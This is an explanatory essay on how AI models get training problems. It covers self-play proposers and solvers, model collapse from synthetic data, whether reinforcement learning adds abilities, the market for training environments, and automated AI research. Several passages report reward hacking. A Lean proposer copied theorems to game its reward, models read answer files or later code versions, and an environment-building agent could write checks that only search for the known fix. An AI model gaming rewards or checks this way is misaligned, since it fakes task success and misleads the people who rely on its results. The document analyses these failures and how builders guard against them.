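In the same comparison, coding accuracy under the SOAR reimplementation fell from 46.6 percent in the starting model to 42.2 percent after 109 GPU-hours. This result comes from a single 20-step run that departed from the original method in five ways, so it is weak evidence against SOAR itself.

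In Lean, the proposer exploited the gradient reward by copying theorems. This test used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, but the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The reference was the gradient of the old theorem's proof. Repeating the old theorem is the surest way to match that gradient, and by round 75, 96 percent of the eligible new theorems were close copies, many with only the variables renamed.

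Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor fixed this:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of different words and symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. From round 60 on, fewer than 0.5 percent of the new theorems were close copies. The solver then reached as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, in one run of each method, the totals were 2,031 targets with the better reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, a difference of about 1 percent. The better reward sped up progress, but these runs don't show that it raised the number of targets the solver could eventually reach.

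Compared with the difficulty reward, rewarding the proposer only for novelty left the solver about eight targets behind on average over most of the run, while the combined reward put it about 14 ahead.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses a different test of relevance. Teacher models break a hard problem into easier ones with worked solutions, then show these to a weaker model that had failed the hard problem. If the weaker model's accuracy on the hard problem doesn't improve, the teachers try again. The test requires no training, but a worked solution might help by giving away a step rather than teaching a skill.

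### Problems from documents and past mistakes

In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the proposer and the solver have the same knowledge, so neither can provide the other with new facts. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) gives the proposer passages from 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question and takes the reference answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The reference answer no longer depends on the solver's vote, and the method works for any subject people have written about, though the proposer can still misread the passage.

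The proposer's reward is highest when half the solver's answers are correct. The reward is about 0.37 when one answer in eight is correct and about 0.82 when two are, so the proposer has less reason than in Absolute Zero to write questions that the solver nearly always gets wrong. Across mathematics and general reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 35.8 to 44.9 percent and an 8-billion-parameter model from 43.0 to 48.7 percent. The models improved less without the documents, without training the proposer, or with questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model.

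To see whether both roles kept improving, Liu and colleagues compared versions of the proposer and solver saved between steps 200 and 640. The step-200 solver correctly answered 55 percent of the step-200 proposer's questions but only 35 percent of the latest proposer's. The latest solver correctly answered 85 percent of the step-200 proposer's questions. The researchers call the documents a nearly inexhaustible source of new challenges, but their longest run was 640 steps, and the documents come from people.

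A proposer can also base questions on the solver's mistakes. In Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, a separate model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, finds where the reasoning first diverged and records the likely cause. In the next round, the proposer aims some questions at the most frequent causes and writes the rest freely. DiagEvo still relies on voting, but it discards questions on which the top two answers got similar numbers of votes.

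Wei and colleagues compared several methods on nine mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, taking the Absolute Zero and SPICE results from an earlier paper:

| Method | Where the problems come from | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| Absolute Zero | The model, with code as the check | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | The model, with voting as the check | 47.9 | 53.8 |
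| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| DiagEvo | The model and its recorded mistakes | 53.5 | 57.4 |

Compared with R-Zero, documents clearly helped the smaller model but made almost no difference for the larger one. Aiming questions at recorded mistakes helped both. This fits the Lean results, in which the solver gained from problems related to what it couldn't yet do. But DiagEvo also has a better filter and an outside model to diagnose mistakes, so we can't tell from the table how much the targeting contributed. The diagnosing model didn't have to be large, since replacing the 4-billion-parameter one with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the larger solver's average by only 0.8 points.

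The loop also works for some practical tasks. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, such as a lookup function. They gave the proposer a subject area, a number of available tools and a number of calls the answer should require, rather than example problems. They argue that without such instructions it would fall back on a few familiar patterns. They also found that a fixed proposer couldn't sustain improvement, and that the two roles interfered with each other when they shared parameters.

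*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the loop to optimization problems and uses an existing optimization program as part of the check. Its model did better than most methods trained on expert examples.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current systems. There are reasons to expect larger models to do better. They make fewer mistakes when writing problems and judging answers, Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, and R-Zero's larger models began to decline later than its smaller ones. Bailey and colleagues expect their method to improve with size for similar reasons, but they tested only one size.

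Other results don't follow that pattern. SPICE added 9.1 points to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 5.7 to the 8-billion-parameter one, and R-Zero's gains on Qwen models also shrank slightly between those sizes. Many of these models also had not previously been trained to answer questions, so some of their early improvement may come from learning to use what they already knew. A finished commercial model has already learned to do this. The Lean results are better evidence in this respect because the starting model had already been through extensive RL.

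Larger models don't necessarily write more varied problems either. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several large models to write 1,000 tasks each without examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A set of 175 example tasks scored 20.0, and drawing on the whole set to write new tasks raised the score to 29.1. So even models much larger than those in the self-play experiments wrote a narrow range of tasks unless they had examples. None had trained as a proposer, though, and more detailed instructions might have helped.

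The comparison with the 671-billion-parameter prover also shows that optimization power can sometimes replace practice problems. The larger model proved nearly as many theorems in four attempts as the small one did after 200 rounds of writing and solving its own problems. A developer who already has the larger model may have little reason to use self-play on the smaller one. Self-play would matter more for theorems that the largest available model can't prove, but Bailey and colleagues didn't test their method on those.

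Their proposer also had an unusually easy task. In Lean, it only had to write the problem statement, because the language comes with a checker. A proposer for robot control would have to supply a goal, a simulated world and a way to score the result, and a mistake in any of them could make the problem useless. Tasks such as forming a scientific hypothesis may have no accepted way to score the result. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research on language models and found that most of it is in fields where software can verify the answers.

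## Why training on synthetic data levels off

A model can also generate training data without writing new problems, by producing more solutions to the problems it already has or more text like the text it learned from. Repeated training on such synthetic data usually helps for a few rounds, then stops helping. The model may have learned all it can from its problems, the verifier may be accepting the model's remaining mistakes, or the training algorithm may be failing to improve the model on problems it could still learn from. All three produce the same flat curve, but new problems would not fix a verifier that accepts wrong answers.

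### Rare cases disappear first

The best-known failure is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that indiscriminate training on model-generated text causes irreversible defects, and that the models lose rare cases first.

A small example shows how a model trained on its own output can lose information. Suppose a corpus has 100 words and "heron" appears once. The model is a list of word frequencies, and it produces the next corpus by drawing 100 words at those frequencies. The chance that it never draws "heron" is 37 percent. If that happens, the next model gives the word a frequency of zero and can't produce it again. The chance that "heron" has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and more than 80 percent after ten. Common words last longer, but eventually a single word fills the whole corpus. Drawing more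 words each round only slows this down, since, as the data-processing argument implies, further sampling can't restore what the model has lost.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

In the example, each corpus replaces the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that in practice data tend to accumulate. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained, and the researchers trained a fresh model. The models got steadily worse at predicting stories from the original source when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as before or slightly better when the researchers kept all the stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse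 didn't have to come from people.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the error of the first model. After n rounds,

error when replacing data = c × n

error when accumulating data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each round adds synthetic data to the existing data, the new data make up only 1/i of the total in round i. Their noise therefore adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first round's did, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Another policy discards the real data but generates i times as much synthetic data in round i. Its error after n rounds is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

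| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | c |
| 10 | 10c | about 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | about 5.2c | 1.63c |

Accumulation stops the collapse, but in this model it never brings the error below c. It also worked less well for image generators, whose error on pictures of faces still rose slowly as details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

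More recent work examines which synthetic data are worth keeping. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on checked synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset. Unchecked data can also help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Qwen model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on its own raw output, while a Llama model improved much less. The Qwen model gained most from its own text, less from text by a smaller model in the same family, and least from text by other model families. This suggests that the training strengthened abilities it already had.

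Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside input degrade, but practical systems don't have to run that way. Nobody has established how little outside input is enough.

### Training on a model's own answers

In the self-training method STaR, a model attempts a set of problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, trains on it and repeats the process. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who proposed the measure of learnable information gain, STaR raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 44.0 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.3 to 50.0 percent. The model trains only on problems it has solved, so most of the kept solutions are for problems it already finds fairly easy. Some of these solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

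In the same researchers' 15-round run, the variety of the model's solutions peaked in round three and accuracy peaked in round four. Accuracy also rose and then fell with a Llama model and in programming. The 15-round run followed R-Zero's settings, which reward the solver when its answer matches the majority of its own answers, so a weak verifier may have contributed to the decline.

An experiment by Lin, which Chen and colleagues describe, is clearer evidence that the optimizer is the limit. Lin trained a model to write code with a reward that reliably distinguished success from failure. Accuracy climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the tasks hadn't changed. Two standard methods of keeping a model close to an earlier version didn't prevent the collapse.

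When there is no answer key, a model can grade its own answers. But it tends to overlook the same mistakes when grading as when writing, and rewards based on its own grades can favor the mistakes it is most confident about. In the Mirror Loop study, also covered in Chen and colleagues' survey, models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55 percent, but it rose again after a single outside check in round three. The models weren't being retrained, so neither the optimizer nor a shortage of training problems can explain why they stalled.

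Majority voting limits how much a model can improve, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model practices on 100 problems. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right and comes up 70 percent of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one comes up 20 percent of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 50 percent. Training on the votes teaches the model to always give its most common answer to each problem, so accuracy rises to 60 percent. It stops there because the votes are now unanimous and every attempt earns the same reward. The model also no longer gives the right answers it sometimes gave on the other 40 problems. Real models can do better if practice on one problem helps with another, but R-Zero still got most of its gains in the first round.

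### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-training depends on a model being better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Acting as its own judge, it accepts all the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 30. If it learns to write only the kind of answer it accepts, about 71 percent of its answers (50 out of every 70) will be right. The judge now accepts everything, so more rounds won't help, even though about 29 percent of the answers are still wrong. More problems of the same kind won't help either, because the judge would miss the same kinds of mistakes on them.

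A better judge would reopen the gap, and one method, Self-Trained Verification, trains the judge as well. Chen and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

A proof checker keeps rejecting bad proofs even if the model learns to write more of them. Selection with such a checker stops helping only when the model either always succeeds or always fails on each of its problems.

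### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even with a reliable verifier, RL might only make a model more consistent at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

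Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. RL raises its success rate on A to 90 percent and lowers it on B to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run on 2,000 problems, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within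 256 attempts fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

One objection is that a model can guess a right answer given enough tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds gains from RL at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that the original model solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

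Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that RL mainly makes models more reliable. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 problems right after RL that it had got wrong before, but the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after 200 steps of RL, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher with one attempt but 3.4 points lower with 64. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) cites work in which a model kept improving while it trained on a single problem it had already mastered, mostly because it formatted its answers better.

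*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released RL models with the models they started from. It splits each gain into finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. At tight limits, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. On one group of problems where RL had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original scored 44 percent and the trained models scored 68 percent, but the original scored 80 percent when given 64,000 tokens. When the original had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 points. Of the 144 physics problems that seemed to be newly solved, only 3.5 percent held up under further checking.

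Allowing only eight attempts makes the result more striking, because problems the original model might solve on a ninth attempt count as new. However, the released models had trained mainly on mathematics, so physics is a hard test of what they learned.

### Longer training and harder problems

The main counterexample to Yue and colleagues' claim was ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Its developers reported that longer training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. Yang found that on physics problems, at the token limit used in training, the whole gain of ProRL's second version came from finishing more answers within that limit.

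*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted training from the point where ProRL had stalled. It used the same families of tasks but made 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16.

| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
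| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

When training rewards one correct solution, others that the model didn't try can become less likely, much as in the rare word example. Making more attempts leaves fewer correct solutions untried. The gains are small, and on a few benchmarks neither method helped. But the gains came without a new source of problems, so the plateau at 3,000 steps was at least partly a failure of optimization.

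Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did the reverse, keeping the algorithm and the amount of RL data fixed while changing the problems. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. None of the RL runs improved pass@128 on problems of that length. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Training on problems far beyond the models' range didn't produce such gains.

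Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives models new abilities comes from how familiar the test problems are. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and code, which models see a lot of before RL begins, while studies that found new abilities often used unfamiliar puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, success on a set of programming problems jumped around step 200 and carried over to harder versions, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when every attempt at a problem fails, some outside structure is needed before a model can learn from rewards.

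### Telling the shortages apart

A flat accuracy curve, a growing share of groups with identical rewards and a falling pass@k can all occur under either shortage. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one input and hold the others fixed, as in this table of expected results:

| Change | If problems are short | If the verifier is weak | If optimization is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts at the same problems | Little gain | Little gain, or more confident mistakes | Gain |
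| New problems of suitable difficulty, same number of attempts | Gain | Little lasting gain | Little gain |
| A better check on the same answers | Little gain | Gain | Little gain |

The condition in the second row is easy to overlook. New problems usually come with new attempts, and those attempts alone may produce the gain.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a text game. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After a few failures with the key, the model should switch to the hammer. Before RL, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts were likely to include at least one in which the model switched and won. Runs with about 35 such groups predicted had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 groups and nine in ten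 with 80.

With 400 problems in groups of 256 attempts, only one run in ten learned to switch. Using 1,600 different problems raised this to six in ten, while showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised it to ten in ten. At a level of rarity where no run had learned to switch, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times the training budget. Adding problems helped, but the main limit here was optimization.

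Larger groups weren't needed in this game. With the same total number of attempts, nine runs in ten succeeded with groups of four. BroRL did gain from much larger groups, so the best way to use extra attempts probably depends on the task and on how far training has gone. The chest game is also unusually favorable to repetition because all its problems train the same skill. Repetition would probably stop helping much sooner on a set of competition problems that each need a different idea.

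## Where AI companies get their training problems

When repeating old problems stops helping, AI companies need new ones, and they pay heavily for them. For a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The first environments were for mathematics and coding, but much of the recent growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

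### Building an environment by hand

In this industry, an environment is a setting plus the actions a model can take in it. Each task adds an instruction and a verifier. An imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

Suppose a company wants its model to do a financial analyst's routine research. Engineers build an imitation of the Bloomberg terminal, which analysts use to look up company data. A finance professional then writes a task, such as finding the annual growth rate of several companies' revenues over five years, and works out the answers. If one company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million, the right answer is 10 percent, because 10 percent annual growth compounds to about 61 percent over five years. A model that divides 61 by five will answer 12.2 percent. The verifier's tolerance must be wide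 enough to accept 9.99 percent but narrow enough to reject 12.2 percent.

Next, the builders look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work. For example, the model might find the file that holds the answers. In software tasks, models have looked at later versions of the program that already contained the solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

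The builders also have to adjust the difficulty of the tasks. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another expert has to try it without seeing the answer. Once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent, a developer might drop the task.

Wording alone can change a task's difficulty a lot. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings. Agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when a task gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

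### Prices and suppliers

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed imitation of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |

Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Companies can use an imitation website to train several generations of models, but its tasks get used up.

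In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments, nearly all of them small startups with one to three customers. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites. Investors expect the market to grow. In *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, Dina (2026) notes that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped fund one such startup.

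Firms that hire experts for AI companies have grown quickly. One such firm is Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Handshake's gross revenue from AI training has reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026 and at most $10 million one year earlier. Some of that money pays experts to grade models' answers rather than create new problems.

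### Tasks mined from code repositories

Software companies and volunteers have already produced millions of potential training problems. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and many pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub fix a reported bug and add a test for it. Each of these has everything needed for a training problem, with the program before the fix as the starting situation, the bug report as the goal, and the test as the check.

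Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, automated the conversion at the Chinese company Alibaba. For each pull request, their system works as follows:

1. A language model separates the changes to the tests from the fix itself.
2. An AI agent installs the unfixed program and writes a short script that checks whether the bug is gone.
3. The system runs the script on the broken program, where it should fail, and on the fixed one, where it should succeed. If either result is wrong, the agent tries again.
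4. A language model reads the script and rejects it if it never runs the program.

The last step is there because the building agent can cheat too. It could write a script that searches the program's text for a line from the known fix. That script would tell the two versions apart, but it would reject a correct fix written differently. In a test on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the versions apart for 85 percent of them, but the share drops to 77.8 percent when counting only scripts that did so by running the program. A smaller model that Alibaba trained for this job reached 78.4 percent on that stricter count.

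The researchers started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed those that had no tests or changed too much of the program, and gave priority to those linked to a bug report, which left about 1 million. The agent built working environments for 75.9 percent of these. Some extra tasks from unlinked pull requests brought the total to 807,693, about 2.4 percent of the original number. An earlier project, SWE-rebench, got 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, and the original SWE-bench had about 2,400. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

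Some of the 807,693 tasks have vague instructions, some have the wrong software installed, and some have tests that don't match the description, so a correct solution can fail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an AI judge to find these flaws, but it was right on only 79 percent of the examples that people had labeled. Before using the tasks for reinforcement learning, they also removed those that were too easy or too hard for the model they were training.

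Training on the tasks helped. After one model was trained on 500,000 successful solutions, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3 to more than 61 percent. On a version with more programming languages, its score rose from about 31 to more than 46 percent. Reinforcement learning raised a second model's score on that version from about 32 to 42 percent. These results don't separate the effect of having more tasks from the effect of more training. The first model also benefited from a much larger model, which had written the solutions.

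### Inserted bugs and invented software

Mining depends on a stock of work that people have already done. SWE-smith gets more tasks out of the same programs by breaking them. Kourabi and Patel describe four ways it does this:

- A language model adds a subtle mistake to a function that works.
- A simple program makes a mechanical change, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement.
- A language model undoes an old pull request in the current version of the program.
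- The system combines several small bugs into one larger task.

A bug counts only if it makes at least one existing test fail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that artificial bugs don't capture the full complexity of real ones. That seems plausible, although they were presenting a rival method.

Office work has no public archive like GitHub, so some researchers generate whole applications. The simplest way is to have a language model simulate the software's responses. *ToolVerse* (2026) warns that such simulations invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of what has already happened. Its method instead turns descriptions of software tools into working programs, records which tools need the output of others, and uses these links to build tasks with many steps.

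*Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 generated applications with 10,000 tasks. Each application keeps its records in a database, so a program can check whether a task was done, such as cancelling an order, by comparing the database before and after. *EnvSched* (2026) lists two smaller collections: EnvScaler, with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, and EnvFactory, with 85 environments and 953 tasks.

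Training on more environments seems to make agents better. In *Agent World Model*'s experiments, agents that trained on only ten environments got much worse, probably because they learned the quirks of those ten. Agents that trained on 100 improved substantially, and those that trained on 526 improved further. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that agents also got steadily better as EnvScaler's collection grew, and that agents in another project improved as environments were added, up to a total of 400.

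These results suggest that variety was in short supply, at least at the low end. Showing that it was the bottleneck would also require knowing how much the agents would have gained from a similar increase in computing power. Counting environments can also mislead, since *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results than strong competing methods while using far fewer environments and training examples.

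The number of tasks also shrinks when developers select for difficulty. *ToolSpace* (2026) describes a system that produced 34,376 examples for a model to imitate but only 653 tasks for reinforcement learning. The developers kept a reinforcement learning task only if a 35-billion-parameter model solved it once or twice in 16 attempts. This filter is stricter than necessary, but harder tasks stay useful for longer.

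### Experts and scoring rules

When software can't check the work, companies often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model applies to the result. For example, an expert might require a legal memo to cite the relevant statute and mention the main counterargument. Mercor, another firm that hires experts for AI companies, offers more than 30,000 of them in fields such as medicine, law and investment banking. Its platform includes an AI system for interviewing them, according to Contrary Research. The experts write rubrics and help build environments.

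Some companies also have models write rubrics, using facts the models retrieve from reliable sources. Kourabi and Patel think this will improve as models do, but say that people still write most rubrics and that AI companies mainly buy human work. So far, the recruiting of experts seems to have been automated more than the work they do.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who have a language model do the job for them. A company could then pay hundreds of dollars for a task it could have generated itself.

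### What the spending shows

Companies' rising spending on problems shows that they value having more of them, but not that problems are the bottleneck, because the same companies are also spending more on computing power. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). That is a rate of about $18 billion a year, or about 18 times the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments.

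The ratio matters because a company that divides its budget well gets as much progress from its last dollar of computing power as from its last dollar of environments. Otherwise it would move money from one to the other. At these rates, 1 percent more computing power costs $180 million and 1 percent more environments cost $10 million, so if each dollar brings the same progress, the extra computing power brings 18 times as much. Computing power would then be the bottleneck, as measured by elasticity.

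But the 18-to-1 ratio is rough. The computing bill presumably includes the cost of serving customers, and the $1 billion may leave out the work of Anthropic's own staff. A bigger weakness is the assumption that a company can buy as many good problems as it wants at the going price. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on revenue was how hard it was to make more tasks at the required quality. If most suppliers are in that position, AI companies would buy more good tasks at today's prices but can't get them, and their low spending on environments would reflect a shortage.

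Some sellers argue that companies should pay more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) made this case for Mechanize, a company that builds environments, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected that an attempt at a typical task would soon take 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, computing would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They argued that using so much computing power on a $100 task would waste most of it. In August 2025, they predicted that within about a year, companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. They also expected companies to move away from generated tasks.

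Cheap tasks aren't necessarily bad, though bad ones do waste computing power. Alibaba's models improved after training on tasks that software had built automatically. Some months after the prediction, Barber and Denain heard prices that were mostly below a few thousand dollars, though the year wasn't over. The prediction is also hard to check because leading companies publish little about what they use to train their flagship models.

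A falling cost per usable task would be better evidence about supply, because it would show that progress in AI makes problems easier to produce. The cost has fallen for software repair tasks. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports that, with the model Kimi K2, the model fees for building an environment in Python, Go, Java or JavaScript were 48 to 82 cents with one older method and 9 to 12 cents with the paper's own method. These fees exclude the cost of the computers that run the programs and of removing bad tasks, but they are thousands of times lower than the price of a typical expert-written task. The figures above for expert-written tasks come from a single period, so they can't show whether those prices are falling.

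### What automation has not yet made cheap

Cheap repair tasks may not be what companies need most. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others. Mathematics problems are also easy to produce, but one founder said that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other work.

Buyers increasingly want long tasks that involve several programs and many steps. These tasks are harder to build and use more computing power per attempt. Erdil and colleagues calculate that a task using five times as many tokens costs five times as much to train on. A shift toward longer tasks could therefore make both problems and computing power scarcer.

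Work without clear answers is even harder to turn into problems. To build GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared the model's work with a professional's, because no program could score a slide deck or a commercial. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues write that as tasks approach or exceed expert level, human judges may need a model's help to find mistakes.

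Better models could automate more of this work. Building agents already write tests, fix their own failed attempts and reject some fake checks. A system called Agent-World looks for an agent's weaknesses and generates tasks aimed at them, so the tasks can change as the agent improves. If models also become reliable at writing and applying rubrics, companies could produce tasks in law or medicine nearly as cheaply as they now produce software repair tasks. I think whether models will become reliable at this is the main uncertainty, because they can already write tasks in enormous numbers, but companies lack scoring they can trust on long or open-ended work.

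More environments might still do little for self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that training in an environment improves models at that kind of task, but doubts that these gains will make them much better at designing experiments or building their successors. Developers can train models on AI research directly, and Barber and Denain mention environments in which a model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That task has a clear score, but the model doesn't have to choose the research question.

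## Who chooses the questions in automated AI research

Making a training run faster is only one step in a cycle of AI research. Suppose a laboratory's newest model loses track of what it is doing on tasks that take many hours, and a team wants to find out why. The table shows the team's work through one cycle. Its last column draws on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of the company's research its model Claude had taken over by about May 2026.

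| Step | Example | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Improve long tasks instead of making the model cheaper to run | Small; people set most goals |
| Form an idea | Perhaps the training exercises were too short | Agents proposed their own hypotheses in one project |
| Design the experiment | Train one small model on short exercises and another on long ones, with equal computing power | Agents designed every experiment in the same project |
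| Run it | Write the code, start the training, fix what breaks | Most of the work |
| Interpret the result | The second model scores 4 points higher, which may be luck | Shared; people still judge which results to trust |
| Choose the next step | Repeat the test with a larger model, or drop the idea | Suggestions, sometimes better than the researcher's choice |

### From writing code to running a project

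The fourth step has changed most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

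Anthropic also gives each new model the same small experiment. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up as much. People supplied the whole problem, including the code, the goal and the checks.

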